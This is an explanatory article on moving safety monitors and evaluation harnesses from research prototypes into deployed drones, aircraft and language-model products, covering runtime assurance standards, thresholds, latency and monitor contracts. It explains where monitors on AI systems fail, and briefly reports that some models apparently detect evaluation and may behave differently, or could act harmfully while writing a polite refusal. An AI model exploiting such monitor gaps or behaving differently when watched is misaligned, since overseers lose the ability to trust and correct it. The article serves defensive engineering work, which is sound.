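# Transferring safety monitors and evaluation harnesses from AI research prototypes into deployed systems

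## What safety monitors and evaluation harnesses are, and what it means to transfer them

A safety monitor is a component that watches an AI system's inputs, internal state, outputs or actions while the system runs, and raises an alarm or triggers a response when a stated condition holds. An evaluation harness is a program that tests an AI system. It contains the tasks and the test environment, scores the results and keeps the log. Engineers use both in aircraft, road vehicles, medical devices and products built on large language models, the AI models behind chatbots.

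Many of these components begin as research prototypes. Researchers build one to show that an idea works, test it on data chosen for that purpose, and publish the result. Transfer means using such a component in a deployed system, whether unchanged, adapted or rewritten. A monitor's host system is the deployed system it watches, and the host model is the AI model inside that system.

### A drone monitor and a test suite

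Volocopter, a German maker of electric multi-rotor aircraft, worked for three years with academic and aerospace researchers to bring monitors into its development process. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes several, including one for a geofence, the boundary of the area in which a drone may fly. The basic geometry appeared earlier in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020). The monitor draws a line from the drone's last position to its current one, solves for the point where that line meets a side of the fence, and checks that the point lies on both the flight path and the fence. The Volocopter version adds the minimum distance to each side and an estimate of the time left before a breach. It reports to the remote pilot through the ground station and does not steer. Since it needs only position and speed, it works the same way whether a person,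 an ordinary autopilot or a learned controller is flying.

The engineers wrote these monitors in RTLola, a language for specifying what a monitor should check. Sensor readings arrive as streams, other streams compute values from them, and a trigger notifies the operator when a condition holds. One example computes once a second the average altitude over the last minute and alerts the operator when it exceeds 300.

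Suppose a company wants an evaluation harness to measure how often its chatbot helps people with harmful requests. It writes a list of such requests and sends each one to the model several times. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each request with its success criterion a task, each attempt a trial, and the logic that scores an attempt a grader, which may be code, another model or a person. The guide also distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome, which is the state of the test environment when the trial ends. The distinction matters because a model could use a tool to do the harmful thing and then write a polite refusal. The list also needs harmless requests, because a suite made up only of harmful ones would give full marks to a model that refuses everything.

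If the chatbot can use tools, the test also covers its scaffold, the program around the model that provides tools, memory and a control loop. Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", so readers may confuse it with the test program.

### How the two differ

A monitor acts on one case at a time while the system is in use, and has to decide without knowing the right answer. A harness runs before release or at intervals afterwards, on many cases for which its builders have defined what counts as a pass, and it produces statistics. Goodloe, Scott and Perez make a similar distinction for conventional software in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*. Testing demonstrates correctness on specific test cases. Runtime verification, the engineering field that checks a running program against a formal specification, detects a violation during execution and can then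 steer the system into a safe state.

Evaluation statistics need careful interpretation because a language model's output varies from run to run. For products in which consistency matters, Anthropic recommends pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts succeed. If a model refuses a given harmful request 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses all of 100 attempts is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The model would therefore probably comply at least once if a user tried 100 times. A monitor on the same product instead checks one reply at a time and either flags it or lets it through.

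In practice, monitors and harnesses depend on each other. Engineers learn a monitor's error rates by running it through a harness, and the same program can serve in both roles. For example, Volocopter's engineers ran their monitors over recorded flight logs before connecting them to aircraft.

### What can be transferred

A team can transfer seven parts of a prototype to a deployed system: the specification, the code, the trained weights, the test data, the thresholds, the evidence and the safety argument. It can transfer any of these without the others, so the claim that it has transferred a monitor means little unless the reader knows which parts were included.

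The specification states what the component must detect, and at Volocopter it was the part that transferred most easily. Engineers put each monitor into at least two of four environments: recorded log files, simulation, the aircraft's own hardware on the ground, and test flights. Not every monitor reached a test flight. The engineers had to redo the connection to the surrounding system for each environment, but they kept the specification fixed after the log-file stage because changing it would have invalidated the check that it detects the right thing. Code is easier to replace because it can be generated from the specification. Copilot, the NASA monitoring framework that Goodloe and colleagues present, translates a specification into C for a processor or into hardware descriptions for a programmable chip.

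Trained weights are the numbers that a learned monitor acquires in training. The geofence monitor has none, while an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states, consists almost entirely of them. Weights are easy to copy but hard to verify. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, observe that training data encode the requirements that developers want the model to meet. Copying the weights into a new product therefore also copies the old requirements, which are not written down anywhere. Developers can transfer test data without the monitor they were used to test. Ashmore and colleagues want test data kept separate from training data, and they allow for test cases chosen deliberately to demonstrate a particular point.

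Thresholds are the numbers at which a monitor raises its alarm. The geofence specification in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) defines a distance of 3.0 and a time of 5.0 as named constants, separate from the geometry. An operator with a heavier drone could change only those two lines. If the operator forgot, the monitor would still run without errors, but its thresholds would suit a different aircraft.

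Safety evidence consists of test results, proofs and records. A safety argument, which engineers call an assurance case or safety case, uses that evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In Copilot's early years, its monitors flew on research aircraft without a safety argument. The team published papers about them but, according to slides by Goodloe and colleagues, never argued to flight safety staff that the monitors mitigated hazards from a hazard analysis.

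Evaluation evidence loses value when the setup around the model changes. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks about reproducing published research. The same model scored 95% after faults in the grading and tasks were fixed and it was given a less restrictive scaffold. Such a score reflects the model, scaffold, task set and grader together, so it can't be assumed to apply to a product that shares only the model. A safety argument depends even more on where and how a system is used. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes plans by aviation regulators to certify an unmanned aircraft together with its specific operation, including limits on altitude, speed and location. Under such rules, a drone moved from farmland to a city needs a new safety argument, even if its monitor stays the same.

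### Errors, thresholds and distribution shift

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm (false positives), and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that raise none (false negatives). Most learned monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones.

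For a geofence, the threshold is a distance from the fence, and the alarm sounds when the drone gets closer than that. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a simple rule of this kind, in which a recovery controller takes over when the aircraft is within a distance δ of the fence. The paper treats δ as a way to adjust the balance between safety and efficiency. A large δ interrupts flights that would have stayed inside anyway, while a small one may not leave the drone enough time to stop.

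Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a component and the data it receives in deployment. The invented counts below illustrate two kinds of shift for one monitor.

| | Research test set | Live traffic, harm rare | Live traffic, harm rare and inputs unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 500 | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% | 30% |
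| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Harmful cases caught | 450 | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful cases missed | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 5 | 999 | 2,997 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99% | 8% | 2% |

On the test set, nearly every alarm is real. On live traffic, where one case in a thousand is harmful, eleven out of twelve alarms are false. Both error rates are the same as in the laboratory, and only the mix of cases has changed. When the inputs also differ from the training data, the error rates themselves get worse. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, list the usual names for these changes: data drift for a change in the inputs, label drift for a change in how often each answer occurs, and concept drift for a change in the relation between the two. The people who run the monitor see its alarms but not the cases it misses, unless somebody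 checks the unflagged traffic by hand.

### The research setting and the deployed setting

Researchers collect or write their own cases and label them. They often include far more harmful cases than ordinary use would produce, because otherwise they could not measure a false negative rate. After deployment, the data come from users, weather and other machines, mostly without labels. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states that evaluations before release take place mostly in controlled environments, which cannot account for real-world dynamics. It adds that some AI models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

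Harm is extremely rare in aviation. Volocopter designs to a target of one failure per billion flight hours, so no test campaign will contain many real failures. A chatbot with millions of users will receive harmful requests every day, but they may still be a tiny share of its traffic.

A deployed monitor usually has less time and computing power than a research prototype. A research program can spend a night processing a batch of logs on any machine the laboratory owns. In a Volocopter aircraft, where hardware resources are limited, one monitor has to detect when a remote-control computer loses its main controller and fails to switch to the backup within 200 milliseconds. Baumeister and colleagues could not see most timing behaviour until they ran the monitor against a simulation. The limits are less strict for a chatbot, where they depend on the user's patience and the computing bill.

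Other researchers may review a prototype, but they usually review only the paper. Goodloe and colleagues faced different reviewers when NASA engineers asked whether Copilot could protect drone flights against unsafe actions, because the monitors would count as critical flight software and need approval from NASA's flight software safety officials. An error in a research monitor only needs a correction, but an error in a deployed one can hurt people who don't know the monitor exists, and the operator or manufacturer has to answer for it. For AI systems, it is less clear who should answer for errors, and Rao and colleagues still list who monitors among the unsettled questions.

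### From log files to learned systems

Goodloe and colleagues trace runtime verification to the monitoring of system logs in the 1970s and to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, in which a simple trusted controller can take over from a complex one. Work on Copilot began in 2008. According to Rao and colleagues, software companies were by then settling on DevOps, which builds automated testing and monitoring into a program's whole life. MLOps later did the same for machine learning. Publications on monitoring learned systems increased from 2019, which Naveed and colleagues tentatively connect with well-known failures such as Amazon's biased recruitment tool. Monitoring for generative AI is the newest area, and Rao and colleagues describe its best practices, validated methods and terminology as nascent.

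Naveed and colleagues give the broadest recent review of monitoring for learned systems, but they exclude language models and other foundation models. Their search, which ended in early 2025, returned 9,147 results, from which they kept 136 studies: 100 from the academic literature and 36 from preprints, company websites, tool documentation and similar sources. Most attention goes to model performance and data drift. Monitors compare the model's predictions with true answers when these are available. Otherwise, they track the model's confidence, check whether another model disagrees on the same task, or test statistically whether current inputs still resemble earlier ones. Nearly half of the studies use methods that need no true answers. For safety, many use simple rules, such as braking when an object comes within a set distance, and others train a model to recognise danger. In several studies,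 engineers have to set the thresholds by hand.

How the studies tested their monitors matters most for transfer. Laboratory experiments, simulations and similar validation account for 52.9% of the 136 studies, and another 23.5% propose a solution with no evaluation beyond a small example. Only 13.2% fall into the class that includes industrial evaluation. Even that figure overstates how many monitors were tested in industry, because the class also includes surveys of practitioners, and at least two of its 18 studies propose no monitor. Companies may run monitors for years without publishing anything about them, so these numbers describe the literature better than practice. But a team that picks its monitor from this literature will probably find no published trial of it outside a laboratory.

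## Runtime assurance architectures

A runtime assurance architecture lets aircraft engineers put a component into service when the only evidence for it comes from the laboratory. A trusted monitor checks the untrusted component's behaviour and switches control to a trusted fallback, called the recovery function, when the aircraft comes near a safety limit. The engineers have to prove that the monitor and fallback will catch misbehaviour in time, rather than that the component will never misbehave.

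### From Simplex to ASTM F3269-21

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace runtime assurance to Simplex, an architecture that Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 for upgrading the complex part of a running control system without endangering the rest. In 2001 Sha described Simplex as using simplicity to control complexity. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called the scheme "run time assurance" in 2013, and later work added multiple fallbacks and levels of monitoring.

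The standards body ASTM International turned this research into a standard, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for drones but may also suit crewed aircraft.

### The five parts

ASTM calls the untrusted component the "complex function". It can be any component that has not gone through accepted aviation assurance practices, such as a neural network or a commercial autopilot whose source code only the supplier can see. A component is "assured" when there is enough evidence that its developers worked to an acceptable level of rigour.

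| Part | What enters | What leaves | Must it be assured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Sensor and other data, assured or not | The preferred command | No |
| Input manager | Assured and unassured data from the aircraft, plus the complex function's output if the monitor checks it directly | Checked data, with their accuracy, update rate and delay | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Checked data from the input manager | The choice of one source | Yes |
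| Switch | The monitor's choice and the available commands | The chosen command | Yes |
| Recovery function | Assured data from the input manager | An alternative command | Yes |

Suppose a learned controller is flying a drone towards its geofence. The input manager receives the sensor readings and drops or marks any that are out of range. ASTM's example is a magnetometer reading that arrives as a 32-bit integer, which can hold values far beyond 360 degrees. The input manager then checks whether the readings are consistent with each other and with known models of behaviour. A position that jumps 200 metres between two readings would fail this check even if both readings were in range.

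The safety monitor uses two limits. The drone must never cross the outer limit, called the predefined bounds, and if it does, the whole arrangement has failed. The inner limit, called the trigger threshold, is far enough inside the outer one to give the recovery function time to act. When the drone crosses the inner limit, the monitor sets the switch to pass on commands from the recovery function, here a braking routine. Only the monitor controls the switch, which passes on exactly one command at all times. The recovery function must have its output ready when the monitor selects it.

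If braking brings the drone back inside the inner limit, the monitor may return control to the learned controller. Otherwise, the recovery function may keep the drone safely between the two limits for the rest of the flight.

The monitor can check the complex function's output, the host system's behaviour, or both. A geofence monitor like Volocopter's checks only the host system's behaviour.

ASTM also requires the designer to work out where the protection applies. The designer finds the set of operating points at which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, D_M, and the set at which at least one recovery function can keep the system safe, D_RF. The protected region is their intersection:

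D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

If the monitor needs satellite positioning and the braking routine works only in winds below 10 m/s, the drone is protected only when both conditions are met. The designer must ensure that nobody uses the system outside those conditions.

### What the architecture saves and what it costs

A neural network can stay unchanged because the required evidence concerns the monitor, switch, input manager and fallback, which can be small pieces of conventional software. ASTM mentions that automotive components also benefit, since they may have a long service history but lack the records that aviation software standards require.

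Runtime assurance reduces the work for the controller's developers but increases it for the monitor's developers. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the applicant first determines the assurance level that the complex function's task demands, and the parts around that function must meet that level. Aviation grades these levels from A, the most stringent, to E. A research monitor for a level A task must therefore meet level A itself, which usually means rebuilding it.

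Shared code can undo the separation between a monitor and the model it checks. Machine-learning programs usually clean and rescale their inputs before passing them to the model. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that a monitor using the same processed inputs depends on code inside the untrusted part of the system. The team must either raise that code to the monitor's assurance level or give the monitor its own inputs. A prototype in which model and monitor share one data pipeline needs one of these changes before transfer.

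### Can the component change after approval?

According to ASTM, the 2021 edition is also meant to allow upgrades of the complex function after initial certification with minimal changes to the approval, which would matter a great deal to anyone who retrains a model often. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, call this a "stated goal". Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a slide presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describes the same goal more fully, as getting the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to agree that the monitors and architecture are sufficient for the complex function to evolve without recertifying the vehicle.

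There is little evidence that regulators have agreed. When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. F3269 is also missing from the FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), a list for small aeroplanes that takes effect on 18 November 2026. Its absence is weak evidence, because the list covers traditional aeroplanes rather than drones or novel designs, and the FAA can accept other methods for individual projects.

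Safety engineers raise the stronger objection. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, recommends that the complex function remain subject to its own assurance obligations even when a monitor protects it, as a second line of defence against hazardous interactions that emerge only in the combined system. Drawing on current aviation practice, Fenn and colleagues similarly conclude that the AI function must still meet at least level C when the surrounding parts are at level A. A retrained network would then need new evidence at level C, even if the monitor stayed the same.

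Developers following European guidance also need evidence about the model. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann list objectives from a 2021 European Union Aviation Safety Agency document. These cover the training data, the learning process and the trained model's test results, as well as risk mitigation. According to He and Schumann, a complete certification has to meet them all.

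Being able to replace the complex function freely is therefore still a goal of the standard. A team that plans to update its model every few months should confirm with the authority that it can do so freely before setting its schedule.

### Working out the margin

The distance between the two limits depends on how fast the whole chain reacts. ASTM requires the designer to quantify every delay, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. In the simplest case, the margin is the distance that the drone covers before braking starts plus the distance it needs to stop:

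margin = v × (t_detect + t_switch) + v² / (2a)

For example, a drone flies at 15 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². Detection takes 0.2 s and switching takes 0.1 s. The drone covers 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 m before it starts to brake and another 225 / 6 = 37.5 m while braking, so the monitor has to act 42 m from the fence.

Suppose the team moves the monitor from a laboratory computer to slower flight hardware, and detection takes 1.0 s. The drone covers 16.5 m before braking, and the required margin rises to 54 m. If nobody changes the old limit, the drone has only 25.5 m left when braking starts. It crosses the fence at about 8.5 m/s and stops 12 m beyond it. This could happen even though the monitor's logic is correct and its code is identical to the laboratory version.

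The team has to either derive the limit again from delays measured on the target hardware or keep the 42 m limit and reduce the maximum speed to about 12.9 m/s. A real margin would be larger in either case, because this calculation ignores position error, wind and the time the drone needs to reach full braking.

### Ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force uses an automatic ground collision avoidance system on its F-16 fighters, and engineers have adapted such systems to light aircraft and drones. In a crewed aircraft, the complex function is the pilot. ASTM treats the pilot as unassured despite the licence, because on rare occasions a pilot may be disoriented or incapacitated. The system tracks the aircraft's state and the terrain. Brat and Pai write that it first warns the pilot of an imminent impact, then takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. An autopilot flies a recovery manoeuvre,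 and the pilot regains control once the aircraft is no longer heading for nearby ground.

This is good evidence that an automatic takeover can work in service when the hazard is easy to define and the escape manoeuvre is known in advance. A team cannot assume either condition holds for a neural network that interprets camera images.

### Camera-guided taxiing

Cofer describes a system for that harder case. A neural network estimates from camera images where the centreline of a runway or taxiway lies, and the estimate guides the steering. Three monitors estimate independently how far the aircraft has strayed from the line:

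- The GPS monitor integrates the satellite velocity signal and is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can also correct the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor integrates acceleration measurements, starting from the best earlier estimate, and serves when both of the others are unavailable.

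A fourth monitor checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data, which helps the system decide when to recover from a temporary intervention. A selector picks the position monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. The SLOW command shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

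They deliberately trained networks badly to provoke failures. One was trained only on morning images and tested at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents these as demonstrations and gives no rates of missed or unnecessary interventions, so they show that the design can work but not how often it does.

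He and Schumann studied a similar taxiing system in a flight simulator. They used an analysis program to select test runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, then turned the results into rules for a monitor. The network they tested for lighting effects had been trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. It did well around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway. One rule therefore restricts operation to between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., which still allows half an hour of operation after the reported decline begins.

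The design by He and Schumann has two neural networks and an assured fallback. The first network performs better overall, but it fails when there is dirt on certain parts of the camera lens. The second is less accurate but also less sensitive to dirt. When the monitor detects dirt in a critical area, it switches to the second network, and it uses the assured fallback only if neither network meets the requirements. He and Schumann do not report how often the monitor caught a failure or intervened unnecessarily.

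These rules also weaken the claim that engineers can replace the complex function freely. A rule that the aircraft must stay on the runway holds for any network, but the rules about afternoon light and lens dirt describe particular networks, and retraining could make them wrong. Fenn and colleagues add that such switching conditions may come from the AI function's own development, which is less rigorous than the monitor requires. A team that wants to update its model often should base its monitor on the state of the host system as far as possible.

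The monitor's sampling rate matters too. He and Schumann's monitor reads its signals once a second, which may be enough for an aircraft taxiing slowly. At that rate, the drone in the timing example would travel 15 m between readings.

### Where the protection fails

A monitor can catch only the hazards that its specification describes and its sensors can measure. None of the four monitors in Cofer's system detects other vehicles on the runway, so the aircraft could follow the centreline and still hit one. Fenn and colleagues see a deeper problem with inputs that look ordinary but that the network gets wrong. Engineers can't easily specify a monitor for errors they don't anticipate. Many detectors for unfamiliar inputs are learned, which brings back the assurance problem that the architecture was supposed to avoid. The logic that chooses between several monitors and fallbacks may also become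 as hard to assure as the complex function.

Brat and Pai recommend deriving the monitor's specification from a safety analysis and from system requirements that domain experts have validated. They also recommend that engineers verify that the operating conditions assumed during development match the actual ones. This check is particularly useful in a transfer because it would show, for example, that a monitor designed for an empty taxiway is about to be used at a busy airport. The recommendations cover only foreseeable operating conditions, however, and the check would miss a hazard that nobody had foreseen.

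Some systems have no safe fallback. An aircraft in flight, for example, can't stop as it could while taxiing. If engineers added a neural network because conventional software could not do the job, a conventional fallback will probably do it less well. Fenn and colleagues suggest that a reduced "limp home" capability may be enough, depending on the context and how often the system needs it. Where no adequate fallback exists, Nagarajan and colleagues say the designer must either develop one or prohibit operation under those conditions.

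NASA recommends that engineers verify that the fallback is correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor might activate it, and that the conditions that disable the complex function must not also disable the fallback. He and Schumann's second network would have difficulty meeting this standard as a fallback because it depends on the same camera as the first. It may improve performance, but the system still needs an assured fallback.

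A fallback can also create a hazard. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone, designed by engineers at the German Aerospace Center, that ends its flight if it violates its geofence. This carries little risk to people because the drone flies over unpopulated land, but the same response over a city could kill someone. Stopping on the ground can also be hazardous, since an aircraft standing on an active runway obstructs others. Brat and Pai recommend that engineers identify the hazards that monitoring introduces, include them in the safety analysis of the whole system, and weigh the drawbacks of each response against its benefits.

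Needless switching is the remaining weakness. Suppose the drone hovers 42 m from the fence and the monitor uses the same distance both to take control and to return it. A light wind could then make control switch back and forth every few seconds. A separate return limit, say 50 m, would prevent this. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent frequent switching, and it requires them to prevent harmful jolts when control changes. He and Schumann ignore short, infrequent rule violations, limit how often switches may happen, and can phase one component out gradually.

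Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may justify more false alarms. They also recommend running a self-test when a violation appears false and recording data for later analysis. These measures help engineers find a bad threshold after deployment, but the 54 m margin on slow hardware will still interrupt more harmless flights than the 42 m margin.

### Refusals and halted sessions

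A language-model product can respond to an alarm by refusing a request or halting the session. Whether either response counts as a recovery function depends on how one applies definitions that ASTM and NASA wrote for aircraft. Brat and Pai define runtime assurance broadly, as monitoring combined with a triggered function such as recovery, a warning or a shutdown, which easily covers a halted session. ASTM is stricter and requires a recovery function to be assured, ready when needed and able to keep the host system within its safety bounds.

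A refusal that the host model writes does not qualify, because no switch has taken place. The refusal is another output of the complex function, and the same model might comply when the user tries again.

A fixed message that ordinary code sends after an alarm comes much closer. Engineers can test the code thoroughly, and the message is always available. If the only danger is in what the user would read, withholding the reply removes it. Many chatbots display a reply while the model is generating it, so a monitor that needs a second to assess the text will let some of it through unless the product delays the display by at least that long. A refusal can also do harm. Someone who asks what to do after an overdose may need emergency instructions, so the safe fallback there would be a reviewed text that contains them.

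Halting is harder to justify when the model acts through tools. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave two incomplete copies. Halting its session won't recall emails it has sent and may not stop jobs it has started on other machines. The team would have to establish which states are safe to stop in and provide other fallbacks for the rest, such as restoring a backup or revoking the agent's access.

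The monitor is a bigger obstacle than the fallback. An engineer can derive a geofence limit from speed, delay and braking, but there is no comparable formula for the score at which a classifier should block a reply. If the classifier is itself a learned model, it would count as unassured under ASTM's rules until its developers produced the missing evidence. A chatbot with a fixed refusal message may therefore have a sound recovery function but not meet ASTM's definition of runtime assurance.

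## Interfaces and contracts between a monitor and its host system

A runtime assurance architecture works only if the monitor receives the right signals in time. A team that moves a monitor to a new host system must reconnect it, and how much work this takes depends largely on where the monitor attaches.

### Four places to attach a monitor

| Attachment point | Access the team needs | What the monitor can read | What breaks when the host changes |
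|---|---|---|---|
| Message bus between components | A connection to the bus and the definitions of its messages | Sensor values, commands and status reports, but nothing that stays inside a component | Renamed signals, new units, slower updates |
| Text going in and out of a model | A place in the product's code on either side of the model | Prompts, retrieved documents and replies | Longer conversations, new languages, a model that writes differently |
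| Gate on tool calls | Control of the scaffold | The tool's name and arguments, plus any history the scaffold passes on | New tools, changed arguments, any route to the outside that skips the gate |
| Internal activations | The model's weights and the program that runs it | The numbers the model computes as it reads and writes | Any retraining or replacement of the model |

R2U2, a runtime verification engine, can attach to the bus in NASA's core Flight System, a software framework for spacecraft. In *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*, Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier describe their work on R2U2 for the Lunar Gateway, a NASA project for a space station near the Moon. The Gateway engineers wanted a monitor independent of the flight software's implementation. R2U2 used to identify signals by number. Kempa and colleagues added an option to match them by name, so engineers can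 change a data structure without rewriting the specification. However, matching names won't reveal a change in a signal's units, such as from metres to feet.

A bus monitor reads copies of messages, so it doesn't delay them. But it uses processor time, and another component may act on a message before the monitor raises an alarm.

Text monitors suit companies that rent a model from a supplier, because the monitors don't need access to the model's internals. *Multimodal Guardrails*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, places them in a layer between the model and all other components. The delay they add can be short. The monitor in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) outputs a single token (a word or word fragment) that means allow or block. At 5 to 50 requests a second, its median delay was 19 to 25 ms and its 90th percentile was 57 to 61 ms. These figures exclude network time and apply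 to texts of up to 4,096 tokens.

The delay a gate adds to a tool call depends on whether it applies fixed rules or calls another model. Rule-based checks in *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) took about 0.1 to 0.26 ms on average, measured with a mock model. The model-based gate in *StepGuard* (2026) took about 600 ms per call. With 4.22 calls per task, that came to 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total task time. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) took 1.57 seconds per step, on top of the agent's own 3.75, but it also gave a reason and, in uncertain cases, a question for the human operator. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, took 0.15 seconds in the same comparison but returned only a verdict of safe or unsafe.

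*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) avoids adding this delay to every call by checking only once, just before the agent replies. The monitor can then read the whole history, including tool results. But the tools have already run by that time, so if one has deleted a file, the monitor can withhold the reply but can't restore the file. A team that needs to prevent actions must check tool calls before they run, at least those whose effects it can't undo.

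A gate also ties the monitor to a particular scaffold unless the team puts an adapter between the two. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) uses one adapter interface to run agents in three scaffolds and applies the same three checks before each tool step.

Activation probes need the closest access to the host model. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) assumes that a monitor can observe only a language model's outputs and a few internal signals such as probabilities. This is realistic for a customer of a model supplier, but a company that runs its own model can read much more, including its activations. A simple probe adds very little computation, since it multiplies each activation by a weight and sums the results. For 8,000 activations, it needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs billions. However, a probe may stop working correctly when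 the model changes. After retraining, the same position in the list of activations may represent something different, but the probe will still return a score. This failure is harder to notice than the error that would occur if a replacement model had a longer list.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Each entry in the table's last column is an assumption that a monitor makes about its host. An assume-guarantee contract records such assumptions. It pairs a condition on the component's surroundings, A, with a property, G, that the component guarantees whenever A holds.

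Kempa and colleagues illustrate the idea with a resource that three tasks share. If the resource is active, exactly one task must be using it. R2U2 evaluates the contract at each time step and returns one of three verdicts:

| Time step | Resource active? | Tasks using it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | A | True |
| 1 | Yes | B | True |
| 2 | No | None | Inactive |
| 3 | Yes | A and B | False |

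In ordinary logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false, so step 2 would also get the verdict "true". The separate verdict keeps readers from misreading the log. If the resource stayed idle for a thousand steps, a thousand "true" verdicts would look like evidence that the tasks share it properly, even though sharing was never tested.

The older version of R2U2 had no built-in support for contracts, so an engineer had to write a separate formula for each verdict, with signals named s0 to s3. The new version needs one named rule, which is easier to compare with the original requirement. The Gateway engineers already wrote their requirements as contracts and checked them against models of the subsystems during design. With R2U2, they could also check the contracts while the software was running.

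### A contract for a language-model monitor

The contract in this example describes the host system. A team should also write one for the monitor before moving it. The terms below are an invented example for a text monitor on a customer-service chatbot.

| Subject | Term | If the term is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | The host sends at most 4,096 tokens | Verdict "inactive"; the host asks the user to start a new conversation |
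| Languages | The conversation is in English or German | Verdict "inactive"; the host passes the conversation to a human agent |
| Host model version | The host runs the exact version on which the team measured the error rates | The team measures them again before release |
| Load | The host sends at most 50 requests a second | The host queues the excess and delays those replies |
| Error rates | The monitor flags at least 90% of harmful replies and at most 1% of harmless ones, on a named test set | The team withdraws the monitor or corrects it |
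| Maximum delay | The verdict arrives within 300 ms of the host's request, including network time | The host treats the missing verdict as an alarm |
| Action on alarm | The host withholds the reply, sends a fixed message and logs the case | The team treats it as a fault in the host |

Under the contract, the monitor's developers guarantee its error rates and delay, and the host's developers are responsible for the other terms. The host's obligations matter because an alarm is useless if the product still displays the reply that triggered it.

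The verdict "inactive", borrowed from R2U2, lets a monitor report that an input falls outside the conditions it was built for, which many monitors cannot do. A classifier that has learned only English and German will still score a message in Turkish, and if the score is low, the host will treat the message as safe. Ordinary code can count tokens and compare version numbers before the monitor runs. Checking the language is less reliable, especially in short messages or ones that mix several languages, so the team should test that check too.

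The error rates make this contract different from the one for the shared resource, which is either kept or broken at each step. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses contracts that hold with a stated probability. Developers who replace the host model can keep the structure of such a contract, but they have to estimate the probabilities again from new runs. They have to do this even for a monitor that reads only text, because the new model may phrase harmful advice in ways the monitor recognises less often.

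### Why practitioners struggle to specify monitors

Engineers had trouble stating such terms well before chatbots were common. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who worked on safety-critical machine learning, mostly for cars and telecommunications. They sorted the difficulties with monitors into five groups:

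- Engineers could not explain the model's decisions. Four interviewees had no access to its internal states, and one said that the supplier kept the details secret.
- They lacked conditions to check. Five interviewees struggled to define suitable metrics, and it was unclear how a model's confidence related to its being correct.
- They had no guidelines for selecting data. A monitor can collect cases for retraining, but without a measure of variety nobody could specify which cases it should look for.
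- Monitoring used scarce memory and processing power in the vehicle and could upset its timing. One interviewee added that a second check also rejects some correct detections.
- Safety standards gave little help with learned models, so companies often relied on a conventional monitor for the entire safety argument. They then had to show that the unassured model could not interfere with the monitor, for example by overwriting its memory.

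Ten interviews can establish that these problems exist but not how common they are. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) later surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Respondents found it hard to integrate monitoring tools with their systems and to set alert thresholds. They also complained of extra work, storage demands and too many alerts. The survey covers machine learning in general, and over a third of the respondents live in Pakistan, so its percentages may not apply to car makers or aircraft companies.

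Naveed and colleagues also cite a study by Lewis and colleagues, who interviewed 20 practitioners and then ran a survey. The practitioners lacked runtime logs and metrics, and they did not know what computing resources were available in production or how long the model could take to respond. Writing a contract would require someone to find out these limits before integration. It would not help if a supplier withheld information or if nobody knew how to define a metric.

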